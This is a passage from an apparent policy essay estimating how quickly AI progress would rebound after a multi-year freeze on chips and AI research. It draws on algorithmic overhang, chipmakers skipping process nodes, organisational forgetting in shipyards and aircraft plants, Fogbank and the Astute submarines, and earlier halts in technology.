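Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their scores on a general capability index as 127 and 149. The sharp break of 2026 doesn't appear in two such indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet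 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR's researchers, that models differ in how well they use longer answers. So a sevenfold acceleration measured by loss doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another sign of an abrupt change. It finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improvement two to three times as fast as before. Both changes happened while companies were buying more chips, so neither shows what research would achieve on frozen hardware. But they suggest that officials running a chip freeze could not rely on the previous year's rate of software progress to decide how long the freeze would remain safe.

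### What a ban on research would leave

A freeze that covers algorithms as well as chips would stop most of this accumulation. Forethought thinks a ban on algorithms research is less necessary if most gains depend on scale, because a cap on training runs would then hold for longer than MIRI assumed with its threefold annual improvement. This weakens the case for restricting research but doesn't remove it, because even if efficiency doubled only every 13 months, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after ten years permit what takes about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

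People could still use published research after a ban stopped new work. All 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue come from papers that anyone can read, and many researchers have copies of the code. Some recent papers would describe methods that nobody had yet tried in a large model. If those methods amounted to a year's progress, they might make existing chips two to ten times as productive, on the range of estimates above, once somebody had found out which ones worked.

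Open-weight models would survive too, since nobody can recall every downloaded copy. Knaan Harpaz puts them three to eighteen months behind the best closed models. After a ten-year freeze on both chips and research, a group that had never trained a large model could therefore start no more than about a year and a half behind the old frontier. It could use an open model as a research assistant, or train a new model on the open model's answers, which is called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with only 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation lets developers use little compute to get back to a level that somebody has already reached, but it doesn't by itself take them beyond it.

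The public record has large gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks that models practise on, and they don't publish most of it. Unlike a new design, these collections can't fit in a ten-page paper. They would survive a freeze only if the companies kept them and still had people who knew how to use them.

Secret research would also add to the stock of algorithms. If eight H100s are enough for about half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, a small team could keep working during a ban without attracting much attention. Nobody else would know its methods, so the team's government or company could have an algorithmic overhang that its rivals lacked and inspectors had not counted.

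## Whether chipmakers could skip generations after a long halt

Unlike better algorithms, better chips can hardly accumulate during a freeze on chips. After the freeze collapsed, engineers would still have to develop the missing process nodes, and they would catch up much sooner if they could skip some.

If the freeze stopped the industry at 2 nanometres for ten years, chipmakers would miss about four nodes, since they usually introduce one every two or three years. They could then work through those four in order or try to go straight to the last one.

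### What a new node requires

Node names such as "2 nanometre" are marketing labels and no longer describe the size of any part of the chip. The important measure is how many transistors fit into a given area. Making the lines on a chip 30 per cent narrower roughly doubles that number, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024).

Engineers first need a transistor that still works at the smaller size. A transistor is a switch whose gate turns current on and off. Smaller transistors leak more current when they are off, so chipmakers have wrapped the gate around more and more of the channel that carries the current. At 2 nanometres the gate surrounds the channel completely, a design called gate-all-around.

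The factory then needs machines that can make billions of these transistors. Lithography machines print the patterns, and other machines add layers a few atoms thick, etch parts of them away and inspect the result. Finer patterns also need new materials, such as coatings that react more precisely to light and metals that still conduct well in very thin wires.

The process recipe sets the order, timing, temperature and chemistry of many hundreds of steps. Changing one step often requires changes to later ones. Each additional mask (the template for one printed pattern) adds a round of printing, etching and depositing, which raises costs and lengthens production.

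Even with all this in place, most of the first chips may not work. The factory has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work.

### Raising the yield

If fatal defects fall at random across a wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories make chips, the yield is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Large chips suffer far more than small ones:

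| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

An H100 is about 8 square centimetres. Real AI chips have higher yields than the formula predicts, because designers include spare circuits and disable faulty ones. But a process that is good enough for phone chips can still be nearly useless for AI chips.

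Engineers reduce defects by making wafers, testing them and tracing each failure to a machine or a step. A wafer spends around three months in a leading-edge factory, so engineers wait about that long to see the full effect of a change to an early step, although they can test short sequences of steps sooner. More money lets them test more wafers in parallel, but it doesn't shorten the wait for each one by much.

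*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that yields rise through deliberate work rather than from high output alone. It also found that companies lose some of what they have learned when they move a process from the development line to the factory, because part of that knowledge applies only where they acquired it. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (2001), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, describe the move as copying complex routines from one plant to another. Intel handles this with a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduces the development line in every detail. Engineers then have to hold back improvements while output grows, a tradeoff that *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* analyses.

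### Why skipping might work

Chipmakers would still know which designs to pursue after a long freeze, because companies announce their plans years ahead and some later designs already exist in laboratories. IBM, for example, developed a 2-nanometre process although it no longer mass-produces chips. Such designs would still exist when the freeze ended, and by then other fields might have supplied better materials, optics and simulation software.

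Skipping generations would also save chipmakers a lot of money, because they would build fewer factories. Companies normally build factories for intermediate nodes because customers will pay for a modest improvement now. After a ten-year freeze, investors might prefer to fund only the most advanced node that engineers thought they could reach.

Some evidence from memory chips also favours skipping. Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) studied seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory in computers, using quarterly data on 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. Early in a chip's production, up to 90 per cent of output could be faulty, but this could fall below 10 per cent with experience. On average, each doubling of a company's accumulated experience cut its costs by about 20 per cent.

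Raising the yield from 10 to 90 per cent cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth. If the cost falls by 20 per cent each time a company's experience doubles, the company needs almost ten doublings to achieve that, or about 900 times the experience it started with.

Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips made a substantial difference in the next in only two of the seven cases they tested. Seven companies successfully entered the market for 64K chips without having made the previous generation, while five that had made it left. If manufacturers learn each generation mostly from scratch, a company loses little by skipping one.

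These estimates are old, and they use prices because the companies' costs were not public. They also become unstable when the calculation includes a general time trend. The average learning rate is then still 18 per cent, but the rates for individual generations range from 1 to 32 per cent. A later DRAM study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found weaker learning after accounting for companies that make several products, and found that the effects were strongest early in a chip's life.

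Goldberg and colleagues used data from 2004 to 2019 on foundries, which make chips that other companies design. They estimated a similar learning rate, about 22 per cent, but found that experience with one technology does help a foundry with others. Foundries make processors, including nearly all AI chips, so this result is more relevant than the one for memory chips.

### Why the missing steps matter

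The seven newcomers skipped a generation that other companies had already made. Their suppliers had sold those companies tools and materials, and had corrected faults the companies found. After a worldwide freeze on process nodes, no supplier would have had customers who had made the skipped generation.

Toolmakers learn how their machines fail once factories run them day and night, and sales of one machine help pay for the next. Defect data from one node help engineers decide what to change in the next. If engineers change only a few things at a time, they can usually work out why a chip has failed. An industry that jumped four nodes might have to introduce a new transistor, new wiring, new materials and new lithography together, which would make the cause of a failure harder to find.

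Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that manufacturers were more likely to adopt a new process if they had production experience with the immediately preceding generation. Experience with older generations made no detectable difference. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be more likely both to have that experience and to adopt the new process. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Irwin and Klenow, since they measured costs among companies that had already entered production, and reaching production may be the harder part.

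The finding implies that years of making 2-nanometre chips during a freeze would help chipmakers mainly with the first node they had missed. By the fourth missed node, that experience would be the older kind, which made no detectable difference.

Chipmakers could probably skip commercial production at some nodes. They could develop an intermediate process on a pilot line, learn what they needed from a few thousand wafers, and move on without building a $20 billion factory for it. That would save money and perhaps a year or more per node, but they would still have to do much of the engineering in sequence.

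### Rapidus

Rapidus, a Japanese company, is attempting such a jump. Japanese chipmakers stopped near 40 nanometres around 2010, and Rapidus wants to start at 2 nanometres, skipping about seven generations. Eight companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in August 2022 with 7.3 billion yen, according to TrendForce. By June 2026 the Japanese government had provided 2.6 trillion yen, or about $17 billion, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026).

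Rapidus has had a great deal of foreign help. It bought its process know-how from IBM, as HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-ben indul a japán 2 nanométeres chipgyártás* (2026) notes, and it prints its wafers on ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Its pilot line started in April 2025 and had printed gate-all-around circuits by July. That is very fast, but the company's president would not disclose how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). TSMC was already reporting 2-nanometre yields above 90 per cent, according to SemiMedia's *Japan’s Rapidus faces hurdles in 2nm mass production despite milestone* (2025). That is very high for a node not yet in mass production, so the figure may refer to test circuits rather than finished processors.

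Rapidus is struggling with SRAM, the fast memory inside every modern processor. An advanced processor can contain hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, each made of several transistors whose electrical properties must match closely. If one cell in a billion failed at random, a chip with 500 million cells would have a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one bad cell. Designers add spare cells, but these can replace only a limited number of faulty ones.

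Rapidus needed working SRAM by the summer of 2026 to stay on schedule. According to 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), people familiar with the project told Bloomberg in November that Rapidus still had none, which puts the company at least several months behind. Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) likewise reports that Rapidus has working transistors but finds it considerably harder to combine them into memory cells.

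Rapidus replied that it still intends to begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). News of a partial delay came on 3 December. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots, will arrive in the original period, and that the high-performance chips for AI data centres will follow in fiscal 2028 or later. A Rapidus executive attributed the change to customers' growing demands.

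Rapidus plans to raise output from 6,000 to 25,000 wafers a month within a year of starting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. But as of July, no customer had committed to buying in volume, according to James (2026) in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

TSMC began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. TrendForce cites a Taiwanese report that TSMC may begin mass-producing 1-nanometre chips in the second half of 2028. Rapidus hopes to be only about six months behind TSMC by that node.

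### China without the best tools

China has experienced chipmakers and large factories but can't buy the best equipment. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and to the rest of the Chinese chip industry in 2022, and export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of the country.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, therefore prints its most advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet machines. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for extreme ultraviolet. Lines too fine to print in one exposure need several, a technique called multiple patterning. The exposures have to line up almost perfectly, and each one can add defects.

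China's recent chips are impressive but still well behind foreign ones. Lee Long Hui (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, describes Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro as the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. It performed about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Ariel Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that engineers who took a Kirin 9030 apart found that SMIC had packed its transistors more densely than before, but that the chip was still much less energy-efficient than foreign rivals.

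Ariel Lee calls the process 7-nanometre class, whereas Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, describes China as approaching 5 nanometres. Both descriptions are plausible because node names are imprecise. Multiple patterning leaves China with larger chips, lower yields and longer production times, and experts told Stokel-Walker that taking the technique much further is unlikely to be economical.

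China is also building its own tools. In July 2026, *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) covered a report that the country had developed deep ultraviolet machines. By September, China had reportedly begun to mass-produce them. Foreign companies have sold machines of this general type since the 2000s. An analyst quoted by Lee Long Hui says the challenge now is to make the Chinese machines reliably and get competitive yields from them.

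One Chinese start-up has opened a pilot line for chips made from two-dimensional materials, which are sheets only a few atoms thick, and hopes to match 5-nanometre chips by 2029 without extreme ultraviolet light (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*). TSMC began mass-producing 5-nanometre chips in 2020, so the start-up would be nine years behind even if it succeeded.

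### A moving frontier and a stopped one

Both countries are catching up with chips that others already sell, so they know which transistor designs worked and roughly how good those chips can be. Rapidus can also buy proven tools, and SMIC uses multiple patterning, as TSMC did when it made 7-nanometre chips with deep ultraviolet light in 2018.

Earlier latecomers borrowed even more technology from abroad. Japanese companies licensed American technology under government supervision. Korea's three big electronics groups formed 22 alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, and Taiwan's state-run pilot plant worked with the American company RCA. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this dependence helps explain why China has struggled for decades despite policies similar to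 its neighbours'.

After a worldwide freeze on process nodes, nobody would be ahead to borrow from. Irwin and Klenow's estimates give a rough idea of how much that matters. In their model, a company's experience is approximately

own output + 0.3 × everyone else's output.

A company therefore learned about a third as much from a chip made by a rival, at home or abroad, as from one it made itself. Suppose a latecomer has made one million chips of a new generation after its rivals have made 100 million. It has as much experience as if it had made 31 million chips itself, while a pioneer that has made one million, with no rivals, has only that experience. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the latecomer's costs are about a third of the pioneer's. The data can't show how this knowledge passes between companies, and better tools from shared suppliers may account for much of it, but those tools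 would not be available either if the frontier had stopped.

Rapidus also provides a rough upper estimate of the speed of recovery. Leading chipmakers took about 15 years to get from where Japan stopped in 2010 to mass production at 2 nanometres. If Rapidus meets its target for standard chips, it will have covered the same distance in a little over five years, almost three times as fast. For AI chips, the delay to fiscal 2028 or later lowers this to about two and a half times at best. At that speed, by the earlier catch-up formula, an industry would need nearly seven years to return to its old trend after a ten-year freeze. This is an upper estimate because Rapidus has IBM's process, ASML's machines and TSMC's example to help it, and it may still fail.

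Rapidus is an imperfect comparison, because TSMC after a freeze would be a much stronger company than Rapidus is now. Some of Rapidus's difficulties are those of any new company, while TSMC would still have working factories, customers and long relationships with suppliers if the freeze had let it keep making existing designs. But TSMC's own record is a good guide to how fast a strong company moves with nobody to copy, and it has followed the old trend of a new node every two or three years.

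Government spending and advances in other fields could make progress faster than that. The American chip industry had no foreign leader to learn from either, but it had a very generous customer in the US military, which bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits in 1965. Governments in a race after a breakdown might be just as generous, and better materials and software would help too. The speed of latecomers is therefore not a strict limit, but to match it, chipmakers would need money and progress in other fields to make up for everything that latecomers now get from the leaders.

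This argument also depends on what the freeze covers. Phone and laptop processors use the same advanced nodes as AI chips, so Knaan Harpaz's moratorium on AI accelerators wouldn't stop TSMC from developing better nodes for phones. If such a moratorium broke down after ten years, the latest node would already be in production, with its yield problems largely solved on smaller chips. AI chip designers would still have to design new accelerators and compete for factory space, but they would not have to develop four missing nodes.

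## How halted industries and research fields lose their skills

Chipmakers would find the missing nodes easier to develop if they kept all the skills they had when the freeze began. After ten years without practice, they might have lost some, and the freeze would then delay AI by longer than it lasted.

### Know-how that documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully record. An engineer may be able to tell from a pattern of faults which machine has drifted out of adjustment, but not be able to write down a rule for it. New staff learn this by working beside the engineer, so the skill can disappear if nobody does the work for long enough.

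Organisational forgetting is the loss of production skill when output stops or experienced staff leave. It can happen even if the workers remember everything, because they may now work somewhere else. Benkard points out in *Learning and Forgetting* that a company that lays off workers often can't rehire the same people when orders return, so it has to train new ones.

The standard model of forgetting has one equation:

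K_t = λK_(t−1) + q_(t−1).

K_t is the company's experience in month t, measured in units of output, and q_(t−1) is what it produced the month before. λ is the share of experience the company keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, experience equals cumulative output, as in Wright's law. If λ is below 1, last month's production counts for more than production ten years ago.

When output stops, q is zero and experience shrinks by the same percentage every month. If 95 per cent is retained each month, 54 per cent (0.95¹²) remains after one year and 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰) after five. If each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20 per cent, the one-year halt raises costs by about a fifth and the five-year halt makes them 2.7 times as high.

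The equation also implies a limit on how long the damage lasts. If a company has steady output and 95 per cent retention, its experience levels off at about 20 months' worth of production, because it then loses old experience as fast as it gains new. If it stops for ten years, it loses practically all of this experience, but after resuming at its old output it regains half in 14 months and 90 per cent in 45 months. A five-year halt already destroys 95 per cent, so another five years do little further harm.

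### How fast companies forget

The best-known estimates come from Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in huge numbers during the Second World War. As the yards gained experience, the time needed to produce a ship fell to about an eighth of what it had been, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) used monthly data from more than a dozen yards and found that recent output explained productivity better than total output did. They estimated that a yard lost 15 to 25 per cent of its experience each month. At the higher rate, only about 3 per cent would remain after a year.

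Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same yards using primary records from the National Archives, which made it possible to account for changes in the mix of ships. The new rates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". However, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary by Hidalgo that puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 per cent a month, or about half in a year. Thompson's own description deserves more weight than this second-hand figure, which is hard to reconcile with a rate that may be zero.

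Benkard studied the hours of labour that went into each of the 250 Lockheed L-1011 airliners built between 1970 and 1984. The case is useful because output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. At first the hours per plane fell along a learning curve, and the 112th plane took about a sixth of the labour of the first. The hours then rose again, peaking at the 181st plane in March 1980.

A model in which experience only accumulates can't explain this rise. Adding a parameter for forgetting cut the model's squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9. After accounting for the shorter version of the plane that Lockheed introduced in 1978, Benkard estimated that 96 per cent of experience survived each month.

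Lockheed's labour per plane peaked when output was high again and the company was hiring, which supports the explanation that it had lost skills. If it had simply kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, the peak would have come when output was lowest. The union contract made the loss worse because senior workers had first claim on better jobs, so one vacancy could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them.

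| Estimate | Experience kept each month | Left after one year | Left after five years | Months to regain 90% after a ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 75–85% | 3–14% | Almost none | 8–14 |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, in Hidalgo's summary | 94–97% | 48–69% | 2–16% | 37–75 |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, if forgetting is zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 96% | 61% | 9% | 56 |

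The last three columns are calculated from the equation, and the final one assumes that output was steady before the halt and returns to the same level afterwards. The yards that lose skill fastest also recover fastest, because their skill came mostly from the last few months of work and they have less to rebuild.

Even the L-1011 result is in dispute. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas. They looked at strikes during production of the L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, and found that costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. In their model of MD-80 production, strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demand for spare parts explained the rise in costs without organisational forgetting. For the L-1011, they found that forgetting mattered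 much less than earlier work had found, although they had to use a stand-in measure of parts shortages because Lockheed's data were unavailable.

Benkard had also tested the 1977 strike and found that it explained little, so the disagreement is mainly about parts. A strike is a poor model of a freeze anyway, because it lasts only months and managers keep the production line going while the workers are out. A ten-year halt would scatter the managers too. None of these studies observed a halt like that, so applying their monthly rates to a decade is guesswork.

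### Fogbank and the Astute submarines

Two military programmes had trouble resuming kinds of work they had not done for years. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989. When the government later decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, it needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

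Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could reconstruct it, but the product had problems. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity essential to Fogbank, and modern purification removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records, or even interviews with every retired worker, might not have solved the problem. The difficulties cost about $70 million and delayed the refurbishment by roughly a year.

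Britain had a larger failure with submarines. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness finished the last of its Vanguard-class missile submarines in 1999 and began building HMS *Astute*, the first of a new class of attack submarines, in 2001. The gap in new design work was much longer. During that gap the yard shed most of its workforce, and the Ministry of Defence lost many of the specialists who had supervised such projects. By 2009 the programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion over budget.

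Lost skill was only one cause. The yard was also learning to use new design software, and the ministry had transferred some of its own responsibilities to the contractor. But Barrow had never entirely stopped working on submarines, so a ten-year gap across a whole industry could plausibly do more damage. Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing submarines, sent experts to help rescue the project. After a worldwide freeze on chips or AI research, no foreign company would have stayed in practice unless it had violated the freeze.

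In both cases people recovered the capability. Engineers now make Fogbank again, and Barrow has completed at least five more Astute-class submarines. The delays were between about one and five years, broadly in line with the recovery times in the table. But lost capabilities that nobody wanted back are less likely to become famous, so these two cases are weak evidence of how often an industry never returns.

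### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists of science, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the atomic bomb could be uninvented, contrary to common belief. American weapon designers told them in interviews that the work depended heavily on judgement. Computer models left out some of the physics, and designers learned from experienced colleagues and from tests how far to trust the results. If design work stopped for a generation, nobody alive would have that judgement. Textbooks and drawings would survive, but making a bomb would be closer to inventing it again than to copying it.

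They supported this with the history of later bomb programmes, where explicit knowledge evidently didn't make a bomb quick to build. The Manhattan Project took about three years. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years after their government made the project a top priority in 1945. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, but took almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test.

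The comparison is imperfect because both countries also had to find uranium and build an industry to process it, with fewer resources than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi also claimed only that skills would be partly lost. They recognised that a second attempt would have advantages, because its leaders would know that a bomb works and would have much better computers and machine tools.

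Knowing that a goal is reachable probably helps more with raising money than with engineering. After 1945, Stalin could fund an atomic bomb knowing that such a weapon worked, which earlier governments could not. After a freeze on chips or AI research, companies would know that 2-nanometre chips work and that large models can do research, so they could fund work to recover those abilities with some confidence. They would know less about whether nodes and methods that nobody had reached would work.

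### Chip factories, toolmakers and AI laboratories

How much skill is lost depends less on how long a freeze lasts than on what work it still allows. MIRI's draft treaty would let factories keep making existing chips, so the people who run them would stay in practice, but the teams that develop new nodes could not legally continue that work. Retirement alone would weaken these teams. If engineers' careers last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, the most experienced quarter would retire within ten years.

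Related work can preserve a good deal of skill. Benkard estimated that experience with one version of the L-1011 aircraft counted for about 70 per cent as much when Lockheed built the other. If chip engineers spent a freeze on work that similar to their old jobs, they would keep 70 per cent of their former experience, and at a 20 per cent learning rate their costs would be only 12 per cent higher. But Lockheed built both versions on one production line, and Benkard treats 70 per cent as the most that could carry over between different aircraft programmes.

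Phone processors would provide such work under Knaan Harpaz's moratorium on AI accelerators. A freeze on all chip progress would leave no equally close substitute for node development. Toolmakers would have a similar problem. ASML could keep repairing and building its current extreme ultraviolet machines for as long as factories bought them, but the people who design the next generation would move to other jobs. ASML's suppliers are also specialised, and a small one that lost its only customer for a part might close, as some British makers of naval armour and guns did between the world wars.

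Chip manufacturers should, in one respect, lose their skills more slowly than aircraft manufacturers. Benkard notes that people who build aircraft learn mostly by repeating tasks, while semiconductor companies learn mostly by fine-tuning the process. Much of what chip manufacturers learn is in recipes and machine settings, which a company can store. But a stored recipe may depend on something that nobody knew to write down, as happened with Fogbank. Intel's Copy Exactly policy guards against this only while there is a working line to copy.

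Irwin and Klenow's results for memory chips suggest that some of the forgotten skill would have become obsolete anyway. This is less true of processors, because foundries carry over more of their experience from one generation to the next.

AI research groups should recover faster than chipmakers. The field is young, and many of its leading researchers learned the work within a few years. Their code records what they did far more completely than a factory manual does. Under MIRI's draft, they could also keep training small models without approval. But they would lose practice in running training jobs across tens of thousands of chips, where hardware often fails and a bad decision can waste weeks. Companies rarely publish what they learn from these jobs, and researchers don't learn it by training small models.

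Lost skill widens the gap in the earlier catch-up formula. Suppose this loss sets chipmakers back three years on top of a ten-year freeze. They would then need six and a half years at triple speed to return to the old trend, instead of five, and would stay thirteen years behind at normal speed.

### Investors who leave

A halted field can also lose its funding. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a LessWrong post by wolajacy (2026), argues that AI progress depends only on Moore's law in the long run and rising investment in the short run. wolajacy argues that investment would be difficult to restart after a pause because it depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and the mood of the market. A pause therefore "probably equals an AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. wolajacy opposes a pause for this reason, and fears that people might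 then never build superintelligence.

The momentum behind AI is large. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reports that optimism about AI was the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. If spending on chips merely stopped growing, the compute sold each year would increase only as fast as chips became cheaper. At the rate Belrose cited, annual compute sales would double every 30 months instead of every nine. Recovery would be slower than the resumption model predicts, and AI would fall further behind its old trend each year. A freeze that covered chips would also stop Moore's law, the one force wolajacy expects to survive a pause.

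Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, had taken a different view three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). Grace argues that if people stopped AI development, there would be a low risk of it staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace also thinks stopping AI for too long is a far smaller danger than failing to stop dangerous AI soon.

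Grace argues convincingly that development would restart, but the restart could be slow. Investors could stay away for five or ten years before returning, which would greatly affect any estimate of the speed of recovery.

An AI winter is much more likely if enforcement of the freeze fades gradually than if a government withdraws openly in order to build superintelligence. A government that withdrew openly would pay for the work with public money, and its rivals would probably do the same, so they wouldn't have to wait for investors to regain confidence. If enforcement faded gradually, private investors would have to provide most of the money, and they would worry that officials might start enforcing the rules again just after they had paid for a $20 billion factory.

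### Destroying know-how on purpose

In the forum discussion that followed the launch of Plan A, a reader proposed a treaty that would destroy skills as well as hardware, to prevent a fast rebound after a failed shutdown. China, the United States and its allies would destroy many of their existing AI chips, along with the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines. They would also disperse the teams so that institutional knowledge was lost. Governments would then only have to watch for new factories, which the reader thought much easier than controlling research. Another participant wanted the ban to include older deep ultraviolet machines, after which the stock of working chips would shrink as chips wore out.

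One of Plan A's authors replied that a worldwide dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make a hidden project more important. Under Plan A, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage, because everyone else would have far more. After a worldwide dismantling, the same cluster might be the most powerful in the world. The author imagined a world in 2040 where the economy had recovered and talks about a safe restart dragged on, while a hidden project had made AI methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and was a few years from automating AI research. The author didn't think either plan was obviously safer.

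Measured in H100-equivalents, a cluster of that size is only a twentieth of what Broadcom shipped in a single quarter of 2026, but it is ten times the size that MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could find. A country without a chip industry would also have few ordinary data centres to hide it among. A smaller cluster with better methods may be the more realistic danger. The secret team running it would gain a further advantage by continuing to practise while the researchers who obeyed the treaty took up other work and lost their skills.

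Dismantling the chip industry would still be the most dependable way to slow a rebound in chips. A country that withdrew from the freeze would have to rebuild lithography before it could rebuild factories, and few of its people would ever have done either. But dismantling would also disrupt the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospitals, and governments would have to persuade engineers to abandon their careers or forbid them to continue. A government willing to accept that would probably also accept milder measures that are easier to enforce.

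### AI models as a store of know-how

Trained AI models weaken MacKenzie and Spinardi's assumption that skill is lost with the people who have it. A model's weights are a file, so after ten years in storage the model can do exactly what it could do on the first day, and its λ in the forgetting equation is 1. If AI does much of the work in AI research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, a laboratory that kept its models would retain much of its research ability even if every employee left.

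During a freeze, companies could also preserve what their staff know by using AI to interview engineers, organise old test results and turn both into training material for new staff. A modern chip factory records far more data than the first Fogbank plant did, and a model could search those records for a condition that nobody had noticed. A similar search might have found the Fogbank impurity sooner, provided that someone had measured it.

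Public models contain less information about making chips than about writing software, because chipmakers keep their recipes secret and little of that material reaches the training data. Models also can't recover knowledge that nobody recorded. They can propose experiments, but engineers still have to run wafers through the factory and wait for results. AI is therefore likely to preserve software research much better than process engineering.

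This makes dispersing AI researchers a weak way to uninvent AI. Governments would also have to delete the models, which is impossible for the open-weight ones.

Stored models can help people recover the skills that existed when the freeze began, but they contain none of the discoveries that researchers would have made during it.

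## Past halts in technology and what followed them

Jeffrey Heninger's survey for AI Impacts is the widest search so far for technologies that stalled and then quickly returned to their old trend. He found no good examples. The survey has gaps, though, and a few individual halts are worth examining because they show separately what people stockpiled, what they forgot and how quickly they started again.

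### Heninger's search

Heninger looked for technologies that followed a clear trend, paused, and then grew rapidly back to the trend. The pause had to come from outside the technology, for example from a war or a regulation. The growth afterwards had to come from an input that had improved in the meantime, as chips might during a pause in AI research. He checked several hundred graphs from 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which record cost and output, and from 21 case studies that AI Impacts compiled on sudden technological progress. He also considered bans that governments later reversed.

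The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang followed by rapid catch-up. After a long standstill, jet-powered cars raised it rapidly for two years from 1963, and then it paused again. The military had at first kept jet engines to itself, and private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. Even the most expensive of these cars cost no more than tens of millions of dollars, and Heninger suspects that someone would have used a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more. AI companies would have far more money and a much stronger reason to hurry.

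Two other graphs show a pause followed by catch-up, but Heninger sets them aside because nobody had imposed the pauses. Progress in optical cables paused and then returned quickly to its trend, because the fourth generation needed three new developments to work together, while most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators advanced in similar steps as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. The cables are still relevant to whether chipmakers could skip process nodes, because engineers made several changes at once and ended up back on trend. But those engineers worked on the problem throughout the pause, which a freeze on chip research would forbid.

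Heninger's examples of reversed bans include Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became much more efficient in those years, and other countries kept making alcohol, so alcohol might have become suddenly cheaper when the ban ended. He found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sharp fall in price. This is weak evidence, because Prohibition ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend.

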